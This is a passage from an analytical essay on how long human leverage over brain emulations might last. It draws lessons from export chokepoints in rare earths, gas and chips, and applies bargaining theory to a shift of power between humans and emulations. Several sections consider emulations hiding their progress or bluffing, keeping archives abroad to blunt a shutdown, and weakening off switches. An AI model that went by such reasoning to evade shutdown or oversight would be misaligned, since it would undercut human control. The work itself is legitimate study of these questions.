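A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that one of them, or a few together, can cut it off. Governments have several times used chokepoints to withhold something another country badly needed. Three recent examples are rare earths from China, natural gas from Russia, and advanced chips from the United States and its allies. How quickly the buyers found substitutes gives a rough check on how long human leverage over emulations might last.

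### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals whose most valuable use is in strong permanent magnets for electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply. That summer it cut its export quotas, and in September it stopped selling them to Japan, whose coast guard had detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands. According to UnHerd (2025), Japan backed down within four days, but China continued the embargo for another five weeks. China had also arrested four Japanese citizens and frozen high-level contacts, so it is hard to know how much the embargo contributed to Japan's decision.

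*Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), a Council on Foreign Relations report by the political scientist Eugene Gholz, argues that the episode gave China much less power than its market share suggested. Exporters got around the quotas by smuggling or by selling lightly processed alloys that the rules did not cover. Oil refiners, which could manage without rare earths, stopped buying them, and magnet makers learned to use less. Companies were already working to open mines in Australia and California. Many rare earth prices rose tenfold or more by mid-2011, then lost most of that gain by the end of 2012.

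Lower prices nearly undid the substitution. Molycorp, which ran the Californian mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The Australian company Lynas survived with help from Japanese lenders, who had put in $250 million because Japan wanted a second supplier. The IEA also credits Japanese government and industry programs with cutting the country's total rare-earth demand to 30 percent below its 2010 level. Other buyers mostly lost interest. Semafor contrasts Japan's crash recycling program with inaction in the United States.

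Meanwhile China's share of the harder stages of production grew. The IEA estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, but refined 91 percent of them and made 94 percent of the magnets, up from about 50 percent of magnets in 2005. Gholz was right about the ore, but anyone who used his study to forecast the supply of magnets would have been badly wrong in 2025.

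### Rare earths since 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply within weeks, and some carmakers cut production or closed plants for a time. In October China announced license requirements for five more elements and for foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese methods. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

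China won more this time. Under the November deal, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended American export restrictions from blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. In return, China suspended the October controls for a year. Fortune (2025) reports the White House's view that new general licenses amounted to removing the April controls too. However, Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says exporters still need case-by-case licenses for the original seven elements. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of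 the October controls by only two months while trade talks continued.

Buyers' governments have responded by putting public money into mineral supply. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary argues that Western governments learn from each restriction and adjust faster, and cites an American-Australian investment deal and nearly $1 billion in American funding for mineral supply chains. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which now runs the Californian mine, although UnHerd notes that a 2020 presidential order with the same aim had done nothing to prevent the crisis. The IEA estimates that public finance for critical minerals across the advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, over four times the 2023 figure, though governments had not yet paid out much of it.

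Results will take longer. The IEA expects that in 2035, existing plants outside China, with their planned expansions, will meet about half of the demand outside China for mined magnet metals, a quarter for refined ones and well under a fifth for magnets. Refineries outside China cost 20 to 150 percent more to build than Chinese ones and about 50 percent more to run. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for a key step in making heat-resistant magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that refining outside China is growing, but from a small base.

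In the meantime, China's customers are paying more because of the controls. In spring 2026, the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Most of the harm to China will come later, from the rivals it has helped to fund.

### Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. That year the state company Gazprom sold little beyond its long-term contracts and let its storage sites in Europe run low. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off countries that refused, starting with Poland and Bulgaria. It then reduced the flow in steps through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany, and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions wrecked most of the pipeline a few weeks later.

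Russia got some small concessions. Several European companies accepted a version of the rouble scheme, and Canada waived its sanctions to return a repaired pipeline turbine. But Russia most wanted Europe to abandon Ukraine, and Europe did not.

Replacing Russian gas was expensive but quick. Norway and the United States sold Europe more gas, Germany opened its first floating import terminal ten months after the invasion, and Europeans cut their gas use by nearly a fifth. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15 percent in 2023. It was still 13 percent in 2025, mostly because some countries kept buying Russian liquefied gas or wanted to keep their pipeline contracts. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to ban the remaining imports by late 2027.

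European wholesale gas prices rose from around €20 per megawatt-hour before the crisis to briefly more than €300 in August 2022. By early 2023, EU governments had set aside about €650 billion to protect households and firms, according to Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. Russia did well at first, because much higher prices made up for selling less gas. But it then lost its European customers, and Gazprom had no pipeline that could carry the gas from its western Siberian fields to China instead. In 2023, Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

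Europe also replaced one risk with others. It now buys most of its liquefied gas from the United States, and the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 blocked Qatar's gas shipments to every customer.

### Advanced chips

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines needed to make them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company then had about 95 percent of China's market for such chips. The American government was trying to keep China behind and made no demand that China could meet to end the ban. China retaliated, and as a result the United States agreed in the 2025 truce to suspend one of its export rules to keep rare earths coming.

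The controls never fully cut China off. Nvidia sold China weakened versions of its chips until new rules restricted each one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports an October estimate that such rentals gave China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

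That forecast may already be out of date. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a November 16 rule that requires overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule also requires extra licenses for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

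Huawei is China's best hope of a domestic substitute. Cottier and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated the capacity of its Horinger data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and matched that to Huawei's chip sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028, a modest rise for an industry whose total capacity has been more than doubling each year.

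Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The longer Epoch AI report behind that estimate attributes the shortfall mainly to memory. Before the United States restricted sales of fast stacked memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of it, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It thinks Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year, of which only about 240,000 will use fast memory made in China and half will use a slower kind. If Huawei had only Chinese fast memory, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

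Even under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. Smuggling would not close the gap. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Huawei could get in China in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise its output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips would also stay three to four years behind Nvidia's, because Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the best lithography machines.

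Chinese AI has suffered much less than you would expect from these numbers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A buyer that gets a small fraction of an input may still make a decent product by using it carefully, renting more abroad and copying what others have learned.

American officials still disagree about whether selling chips to China prolongs its dependence or ends it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with about the same processing power as the H100 and more memory, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia had long argued that Chinese developers who kept using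 its chips would keep using its software. The Chinese government seems to have agreed, since in 2025 it told large companies to stop buying an earlier Nvidia chip that the United States had just allowed back on sale.

### Why some leverage lasted

| Chokepoint | Other sellers at the start | Know-how needed to replace it | Stock in hand | Time to an adequate substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth ore, 2010 | Two mines nearly ready | Moderate | Small | About two years |
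| Heavy rare earths and magnets, 2025 | Very few | High | Weeks or months | Probably ten years |
| Russian gas, 2022 | Many | Low | About three months | One to two years |
| Advanced chips, 2022 | None as good | Very high | One to two years of memory | Later than 2030 |

A supplier's initial market share is a poor guide to how easily buyers can replace it. China mined 97 percent of the world's rare earths but lost much of its market power in two years. Europe got less than half its gas from Russia, yet suffered far more from losing that supply than rare-earth buyers did from China's restrictions. How much other sellers could supply, and how soon, mattered more than how much they were already selling.

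How quickly buyers find a substitute seems to depend most on how much know-how it takes to make. Gas from Texas burns like gas from Siberia, so Europe needed only ships, terminals and money to switch. Chips and magnets take years of practice to make, and that practice is spread over many companies. Using chips also takes know-how in software. Epoch AI recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

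Stockpiles buy time, and a simple formula gives an idea of how much. Suppose a buyer has *s* months of normal use in store, loses a fraction *f* of its supply, and can do without a fraction *c* of its usual consumption. The stock lasts

*s* / (*f* − *c*)

months, or forever if *c* is at least as large as *f*. Full European gas stores held about three months' use. If Russia had cut off everything at once, removing 40 percent of supply, and Europeans had used 18 percent less, the stores would have lasted almost 14 months, ignoring the fact that people burn more gas in winter. A carmaker with six weeks of magnets that loses 90 percent of its supply and can't redesign its motors has less than seven weeks.

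In every case, a cut-off or the fear of one started a search for substitutes, but the search didn't always continue. After 2010, most buyers stopped paying for alternatives once Chinese supplies were cheap again, even though the alternatives were well worth the money. The IEA estimates that supplying the rest of the world's magnet metals from outside China would cost $60 billion over ten years. A full cut-off could cause losses of $6.5 trillion a year, so the $60 billion would be worth paying to avoid even a 1 percent chance of a full cut-off lasting one year. But no carmaker wants to pay for a refinery that will also protect its competitors, particularly if China can bankrupt the refinery by lowering prices.

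So a supplier that makes a threat and then relents may keep its customers for another 15 years, but if it stays hostile, they learn to manage without it. Suppliers also did best when their demands were small. Japan only had to release a ship's captain, and the United States only had to suspend a six-week-old rule. Russia wanted Europe to change sides in a war, and Europe bought its gas elsewhere instead. This pattern is only suggestive, because the cases are few and differ in many other ways.

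### How emulations would differ as buyers

Of the things humans could withhold from emulations, electricity is most like gas, because it has many interchangeable sellers. The chips, memory and lithography machines they could withhold are the products covered by the American controls, or descendants of them. If the past is a guide, leverage from power supplies would last a year or two at most, while leverage from chipmaking could last well over a decade.

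Emulations ought to be better than any past buyer at designing replacements. A thousand copies of a good engineer could work on Huawei's software problems at once, at up to five times human speed on early hardware. But design is only part of the work. Let *T* be the years that substitution takes a human industry, *a* the share of that time spent waiting for people to think, and *k* how many times faster emulations think. Substitution then takes them

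*T* (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

years. If a human industry needs ten years and half of that is thinking, emulations at five times human speed need six. However fast they become, they need at least five. The thinking share may be smaller than half in chipmaking, where engineers learn mostly by running wafers and seeing what fails. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and having a finished Huawei chip. Emulations could try many variations in parallel, but they would wait the same five months to see the results.

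Emulations would have a bigger advantage in reducing how much they need. Japan took years to cut its rare-earth use by 30 percent. If an emulation that needed 20,000 chips learned to run on 10,000, it would halve its dependence without a new factory, and programmers could do much of that work on machines the emulations already had. Emulations can also raise *c* in the stockpile formula further than any human buyer, because they can put some emulations into storage.

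Emulations would lack the other advantages that the buyers in these cases started with. China had chip factories, a large memory maker, trained engineers and a government willing to lose money for years, yet after four years of controls its leading designer makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Europe had ports, credit and allies with gas to sell. The first emulations could not finance a chip industry, so they would have to persuade human investors to do it. If every human supplier refused, the suppliers' leverage would last until emulations had robots that could both build and run the factories. How long that took would depend more on how fast robots could be produced than on how fast emulations could think.

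Robots would bring back an older chokepoint because their motors need rare-earth magnets. China makes nearly all of these magnets and most humanoid robots, so anyone trying to replace human labor without China's help would have to build both industries.

A complete refusal is unlikely, however, and emulations, like other cut-off buyers, could find another seller. Because the United States restricted China's access to chips, China is now building a chip industry that does not need American permission. By the late 2040s, the optimistic date for the first emulation, that industry may be good enough to supply emulations that Western companies turn away. If the Chinese government wanted to host them, it could then use its own chips, and China would have the leverage over them.

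Huawei's gap with Nvidia is also smaller for emulations than for AI, because early emulations are limited by how much memory their chips hold. Horinger has enough processing power for four emulations of 20,000 H100s each, but enough memory for eight, because its main chip has 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80. On Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's 2026 production, its chips will hold about 180 petabytes in total. Nvidia's will hold around 1,700 if each has 288 gigabytes, as its newest do. Huawei's output is therefore about 11 percent of Nvidia's by memory, compared with under 4 percent by processing power. However, more than half of Huawei's memory is a slower kind, and nobody knows how much that would slow an emulation. Export controls written to limit AI would have to be rewritten to limit emulations.

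## What does bargaining theory advise a side whose power is about to fall?

If human control of electricity would last a year or two, and control of chipmaking a decade or more, both sides would see the decline coming. Political scientists have studied this situation mostly in relations between countries, where a state that expects to weaken may start a war while it can still win. Between humans and emulations, the fight might be a shutdown of data centers, a seizure of human property or violence. The theory covers all of these because it applies to any fight that settles who gets what and destroys some of it.

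### Why costly fights happen

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out the model that most later work builds on. Two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Different odds would change which splits both prefer to fighting. But some peaceful split is always better for both if fighting costs something, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide whatever they disagree about.

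Fearon thinks rational leaders miss such deals for two main reasons. One is that they sometimes disagree about who would win. If both people in his example were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. Humans might say they could live without emulations' work for a year when they could only stand a month. Emulations might exaggerate how close they were to running a chip factory, to make a cutoff look pointless, or they might hide their progress to avoid provoking one.

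The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides know everything about each other. Fearon argues that a declining state may fight now, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. Humans might likewise fight early if they expected emulations to reopen every agreement about rent, taxes and property as soon as the emulations could manage without human help, even if they didn't believe the emulations planned to kill them.

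Fearon points out that the weaker side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall. Humans could try to do this with a switch that would automatically shut down every data center if emulations broke an agreement. But the people who controlled the switch would have a strong reason to disable it once they lived on income from those data centers.

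### How large a shift is too large

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be to make a fight unavoidable by any believable promise. In the model, two sides divide a flow of benefits each year. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can use force to secure a permanent share, but doing so destroys part of the total.

Count one year's benefits as 1, and let next year's be worth a fraction *δ* of this year's. Let *B* be the present value of all the benefits from now on. In year *t*, humans could secure *M*ₕ(*t*) by fighting and emulations could secure *M*ₑ(*t*), but emulations will be stronger next year. To keep humans from fighting, emulations have to offer them at least *M*ₕ(*t*). They can give up this year's benefits entirely, which are worth 1. But nobody would believe a promise to accept less than *M*ₑ(*t* + 1) from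 next year on, since by then they could get that much by force. Their best believable offer is therefore

1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*ₑ(*t* + 1)].

Humans fight if *M*ₕ(*t*) is larger than this. Since *B* equals 1 + *δB*, the condition can be rearranged as

*δM*ₑ(*t* + 1) − *M*ₑ(*t*) > *B* − [*M*ₑ(*t*) + *M*ₕ(*t*)].

The left side is the gain, over one period, in what emulations can secure by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount humans and emulations save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the gain is larger than the surplus.

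The condition becomes simpler if humans' chance of winning falls only once, by *Δ*, and both sides are very patient. If fighting destroys a share *d* of the benefits, humans fight when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose humans have a 90 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 50 percent chance from next year on, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent of the total, to humans. If they wait, emulations will be able to secure 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, by force, which leaves humans with 60 percent at most. Humans therefore do better by fighting, even though it destroys a fifth of everything and both sides can describe deals they would prefer to a fight. If humans' chance were going to fall only to 70 percent, emulations could secure 24 percent by force, and humans could hope to keep 76 percent by waiting. When a fight would destroy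 a fifth of everything, any fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one.

If a fight would destroy half of everything, no fall in power is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. Humans with a 90 percent chance of winning would get, on average, 45 percent of the original total by fighting. If they kept the peace and then lost all their power, emulations could still secure no more than half by force, so humans might keep the other half. Mutual dependence protects peace in this way because each side would destroy much of its own income by attacking the other.

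But humans might not get that half. Powell's condition describes the best case for peace, in which the weakened side still receives the whole surplus. He notes in an appendix that a side with more bargaining power has a bigger cushion against a loss of military power. If humans expect to receive only a fraction *β* of the surplus after the shift, they fight when *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *βd*, which is a much easier condition to meet.

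| Share that a fight destroys | Fall that causes a fight if humans would keep the whole surplus | If they would keep half | If they would keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| 20 percent | 25 points | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 30 percent | 43 points | 21 points | 4 points |
| 50 percent | None | 50 points | 10 points |
| 70 percent | None | None | 23 points |

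It is hard to say where humans and early emulations would fall in this table. Because *d* is a share of all future benefits, it could be large even while emulations produce only a few percent of the world's output and a shutdown would lose little that year. If Hanson is right that an emulation economy would double every few weeks, a permanent shutdown would give up nearly everything that humans and emulations could ever have divided. A government that shared Caplan's doubts about the boom would expect to lose little from a shutdown. It would also have less reason to want one, since emulations that grew slowly would gain power slowly. The government most likely to attack would be one that feared emulations' power but expected little benefit from their growth.

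### Other reasons to attack

Powell shows that an advantage to striking first causes trouble in the same way, because a side that holds back gives the other the chance to strike. No peaceful division is safe if striking first, rather than second, raises humans' chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of everything that a fight would destroy. Suppose humans would win 95 percent of the time if they cut the power without warning, but 65 percent of the time if emulations first sent copies abroad. If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, that 30-point gap exceeds the limit of 25 points.

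Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first starts many wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders thought it very important to strike first, they did not conclude that one side would attack whatever the outcome of their disputes. He thinks the advantage is more likely to make other problems worse by leaving fewer safe deals to choose from. Emulations could make a surprise attack less effective by keeping archives in several countries long before any dispute. If they started during a crisis, humans might take it as preparation for a fight.

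A side can also prefer war because keeping the peace takes too many resources. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to either war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if the two sides together spend a larger share of their resources on arms than a war would destroy. If humans spent 3 percent of all resources on inspecting data centers and staying ready to close them, and emulations spent 2 percent on protecting themselves, at least one side would prefer a war that destroyed less than 5 percent. This is a reason to prefer limits that humans can check using few resources.

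These models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but Powell also considers a government that expects a war to help it stay in office. It may choose war to get a bigger share of a smaller total, even if the war leaves its country worse off. A politician whose voters had lost their jobs to emulations might favor a shutdown for the same reason. Human owners of data centers would have reason to oppose one.

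### Slow declines

Powell's condition requires power to shift by more than the surplus within one period, but Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after some delay.

Emulations cannot make a believable promise about the tenth year any more than about the first. Suppose humans' chance of winning starts at 90 percent and falls by 5 points a year for ten years, and a fight would destroy a fifth of everything. Emulations could secure 8 percent of the total by force now and 12 percent next year. That gain of 4 points is far below the 20 points a fight would destroy, so humans who look only a year ahead have no reason to fight. After ten years, emulations could secure 48 percent, which is equivalent to 39 percent today if humans discount the future by 2 percent a year. That gain of 31 points exceeds the 20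 points a fight would destroy, so humans who look ten years ahead should fight.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, the gain would never exceed about 9 points, and humans would let their power decline. A declining side is more dangerous when it is patient, because it cares more about what it will lose.

A fight may come late because many declines start slowly. If 100,000 capable robots doubled every year, they could replace about a quarter of human workers after eight years, half after nine and all after ten. Humans would lose little by waiting through the first few years, and would benefit from peace in the meantime. They would be most tempted to fight just before the last two or three doublings. Jones and Tonetti's weak links could make the final drop even steeper, with human workers losing their bargaining power almost at once.

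By then, however, most human income might come from emulations' work, so a fight would also destroy more. The risk is therefore greatest if machines replace human workers before humans come to rely much on emulations for income.

### Bargaining over power itself

So far we have assumed that power shifts by itself while the two sides bargain over income. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising side does not simply give up some of its future strength, as the United States did when it scrapped battleships under the naval treaty of 1922. Fearon had mentioned this idea, and Chadefaux built a model of it.

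In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain in each of two periods over a territory they both want and a stock of resources that determines who would win a war. Every offer covers both. He proves that war never happens in any equilibrium where the states make only threats and promises they would carry out, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state hands over enough resources to keep its rival strong in the next period, so the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise. The rising state agrees because it would lose more in a war and because the resources are useful only for fighting.

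For emulations, this means that humans should bargain over what will make emulations strong, such as chip factories and robots, as well as over a share of their income. Humans could accept a deal without trusting emulations if it left humans able to enforce it. But Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which his result can fail, and most of them would hold for emulations.

States cannot easily give up some kinds of strength, such as experience and knowledge. In principle, emulations could give these up more easily than any state. A group of emulated engineers who had learned to run a chip factory could delete themselves and restart from archives made before they learned it. But humans would have to be sure that no other copies existed, and the engineers might regard the deletion as death. Other kinds of strength cannot be given up in part. Chadefaux gives the example of a first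 nuclear weapon, where a state can offer only too much or too little. Self-sufficiency could be similar if it depended on a single missing skill.

The proof also requires resources that serve only for fighting. When both sides want the same resource that makes them strong, Chadefaux finds that war can occur if the rising side is less patient than the declining one and a small transfer of that resource shifts power a lot. The declining side then needs a large concession now to protect its future. A patient rival would grant it, expecting to make up the loss as it grew, but an impatient one refuses. Emulations fit this description well because they run on the chips that give them strength, so giving up chips means losing working time or copies. If they also run fast, they may be less patient than humans over the same calendar time.

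A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor becomes weaker against all the others, and in a three-player version of the model this can be enough to cause a war. A country that limited its emulations to satisfy its neighbors would worry about falling behind other countries that host emulations. Within one country, a family of copies that gave up chips might lose its business to a rival family.

Domestic politics can also make a bargain hard to reach or keep. In 1930 a gunman tried to assassinate Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose signature on a naval agreement had enraged right-wing politicians and the army. Even if a leader survives such anger, the next one may not keep the bargain. Emulations might keep bargains more reliably if they had the same leaders for decades, or restored them from archives to stop their values from drifting, while human voters could replace their side's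 negotiators every few years.

Chadefaux assumes that each side can see exactly what resources the other has. Humans could check compliance with a limit on emulations fairly easily while each emulation needed a large data center, but they would miss some emulations once these could hide in ordinary offices. Humans could therefore enforce a limit on emulations' power most easily early in the dependence period, when humans also had the most to offer in exchange for it.

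### How emulations differ from AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applied the bargaining model to AI systems whose abilities are roughly human and whose goals conflict with ours. He thinks humans and these systems would be unusually likely to fight. The systems he considers learn their goals through training, which gives their makers little insight into how the systems work. Emulations would start with the goals and memories of a particular person, which weakens some of his reasons for expecting a fight but not others.

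Emulations differ most from the AI systems Goldstein discusses in how well they and humans could judge each other. Goldstein argues that people can learn little from test scores about an AI system's chance of winning a war, that its behavior may change in unfamiliar settings, and that it may draw different conclusions than humans do from the same evidence. Emulations would reason as humans do. A diplomat could guess what would frighten or insult them about as well as with a foreign government, and they could do the same with humans. Anyone who held a saved copy of an emulated negotiator could run it in a rehearsal to see which offers it accepted, so emulations would guard their archives closely.

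Emulations could still hide how many copies they had, where those copies were and how close they were to self-sufficiency. As with AI, there would be no earlier war to help either side judge the odds. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and therefore that humans would be certain to win. Caplan's picture of emulations as humble workers bred for obedience suggests that some people would be just as confident of defeating emulations, and a government that thought it could not lose would see no point in bargaining.

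Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. More chips and data make them more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve their successors. Adding chips would make emulations faster or more numerous, but not smarter. Humans could therefore estimate the strength of emulations by counting chips more accurately than they could estimate the strength of AI systems, provided they knew how many chips each emulation needed. Better software could still shift power suddenly by letting many more emulations run on the same chips.

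Goldstein's example of an off switch applies fully to emulations. Humans who ask for one are asking the emulations to become weaker, and any compromise over it changes who will win the next dispute. Compromises over an emulation's right to copy itself or buy more hardware have the same effect.

Goldstein is also concerned about how far a fight would go once it began. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without discussing it, by stopping at "focal points" that both recognize as obvious, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when each side can spare something the other values. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare.

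Emulations would remember the Geneva Conventions, and an emulated lawyer would be as much a civilian as a human one. But their data centers might be inside human cities, and many familiar rules would be hard to apply to emulations. Pausing an emulation does it little harm, deleting an hour-old copy does somewhat more, and erasing every copy of a person is surely a killing. Both sides might come to treat destroying a person's last archive as forbidden. Agreeing on that rule in peacetime would be much safer than hoping each side guessed it during a fight.

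Goldstein's remedies include making AI minds more like human ones, measuring AIs' abilities better, slowing their growth, trading with them and letting them take part in democratic politics. Emulations would have human minds from the start, but the other remedies would still depend on what humans and emulations agreed to.

### Does thinking faster help?

Since a fight becomes more likely if humans expect to get little of the surplus, it matters how the two sides would divide it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed two sides who take turns making offers, with every delay reducing the value of a deal to them. If they have complete information and make no empty threats, they agree at once, and the more patient side gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, emulations' share of the surplus is

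*r*ₕ / (*r*ₕ + *r*ₑ),

where *r*ₕ and *r*ₑ are the yearly rates at which humans and emulations discount the future.

The result is extreme for fast minds. To illustrate with a calculation that is not Rubinstein's, suppose humans discount by 5 percent per calendar year, and emulations discount by 5 percent per subjective year while running 1,000 times faster. Per calendar year, emulations' discount rate is then 1,000 times the human rate, so they get 1/1,001 of the surplus, or about 0.1 percent, and humans get the rest. A week of delay costs humans about 0.1 percent of a deal's value, but it costs emulations 63 percent because they experience it as 19 years.

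However, emulations could make the wait feel shorter, and so bargain more patiently, by running more slowly during the talks. If they run at *k* times human speed and discount subjective time at the human rate, their share is 1/(1 + *k*). This is 17 percent at five times human speed, which is about the most that early hardware may allow. It rises to 50 percent at human speed and 91 percent at a tenth of human speed. If emulations paused between offers, they would feel no delay, and only humans would be in a hurry.

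Pausing would not help an emulation with rent or loan payments falling due. For anyone in business, including such emulations, patience depends more on interest rates than on feelings. If humans and emulations could borrow and lend at the same rate, a month's delay would cost both the same percentage, and they would split the surplus evenly however fast either side thought. Most emulations in Hanson's economy would be in debt and might pay higher rates than their human creditors, in which case their debts would give humans more of an advantage than their clock speed would.

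A more serious objection is that Rubinstein's formula leaves out changes in the outside options during the talks. Emulations could use the time to make themselves harder to threaten. If humans took 18 months to agree among themselves on an offer, and robots doubled in number every year, emulations would have 2.8 times as many robots when the offer arrived. Even very impatient emulations might prefer to wait if a year's delay would let them do without human workers.

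DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes a separate phase for this preparation. Before talks begin, each AI system in the model can think about strategy, develop new capabilities or make commitments that the other can verify, perhaps by adopting a decision procedure that the other can inspect. An emulation would find such a commitment much harder to make, because nobody could verify its promises by inspecting the wiring of its simulated brain. But it could still plan and develop new capabilities before the talks. During a 12-hour break, it would have well over a year to prepare its reply at 1,000 times human speed, and two and a half days at five times human speed. The extra time would be most useful in complicated talks, where a clause that humans had not thought through could harm them more than any delay.

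### Strike, delay or settle

A declining side can fight while it is still strong, slow its rival's growth, or try to settle before it loses its power. Fighting is most tempting when the side expects to win quickly and with few losses. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines 12 power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It argues that war is likely when the declining state plans a fast war of maneuver, and that the shift passes peacefully when the state could only fight a war of attrition. By that standard, humans would be most tempted at the beginning, when they could stop an emulation in minutes by cutting the power to one campus. They would be less tempted once hundreds of thousands of small emulations were running in many countries, because they would then face a war of attrition.

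In the models, though, the winner keeps its prize forever. A shutdown would not give humans such a lasting victory, because they would still know how to build emulations and another country could start again. If a strike kept emulations away for ten years, it would secure about 18 percent of the value of a permanent victory, assuming steady benefits and a discount rate of 2 percent a year. As Hanson warned about bans, the next emulations would also start on cheaper computers, leaving humans less time to react. Striking would also mean deleting or imprisoning minds that remember being people, some of whom would have human families. That is a grave wrong whatever the balance of power, and it would give any surviving emulations a good reason never to trust humans again.

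Delay requires less sacrifice and can remove the reason to fight. In the example of a ten-year decline, humans who discounted at 2 percent a year had reason to fight. If the same decline took 30 years, the gain in what emulations could secure by force would be worth at most 18 points today, less than the surplus of 20 points. Peace would then be possible, provided humans could keep most of the surplus. Limits on new chips and building permits could slow emulations' growth.

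A delay works best if all the main host countries and chipmakers take part and humans use the extra time to make a settlement easier to enforce. Emulations might accept slower growth as part of a bargain over power, especially if the alternative were a fight. If humans imposed slower growth without offering anything in return, emulations would have more reason to look for other suppliers, and perhaps to strike first.

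Settling early is the best choice when a fight would be very destructive and emulations have something lasting to hand over. Humans' terms get worse as they wait. In the example of the ten-year decline, if the two sides split the surplus evenly, humans could get 82 percent of everything in a deal made in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Their share falls another 4 points with each year they wait, as long as the decline continues.

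But once humans lost power, emulations could reopen the first-year deal, much as a government can raise a mine's taxes once the owner has dug it. A promise of 82 percent forever would be worth little if nobody could enforce it after ten years. Humans would do better to accept a smaller share that came with lasting control over something emulations needed, or with ownership under laws that emulations also needed for protection from one another.

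## What could humans obtain while the dependence lasts?

Humans could ask early emulations for income, peace, slower growth, a say in whose brain is emulated first, and land and energy reserved for humans. These terms differ most in what would keep them in force once emulations no longer needed human labor.

| Term | Humans get | Emulations get | Who enforces it | Once emulations are self-sufficient |
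|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, loans and taxes | Income without work | Credit, hardware, permission to copy | Courts and tax offices | Binds if emulations hold property under the same law |
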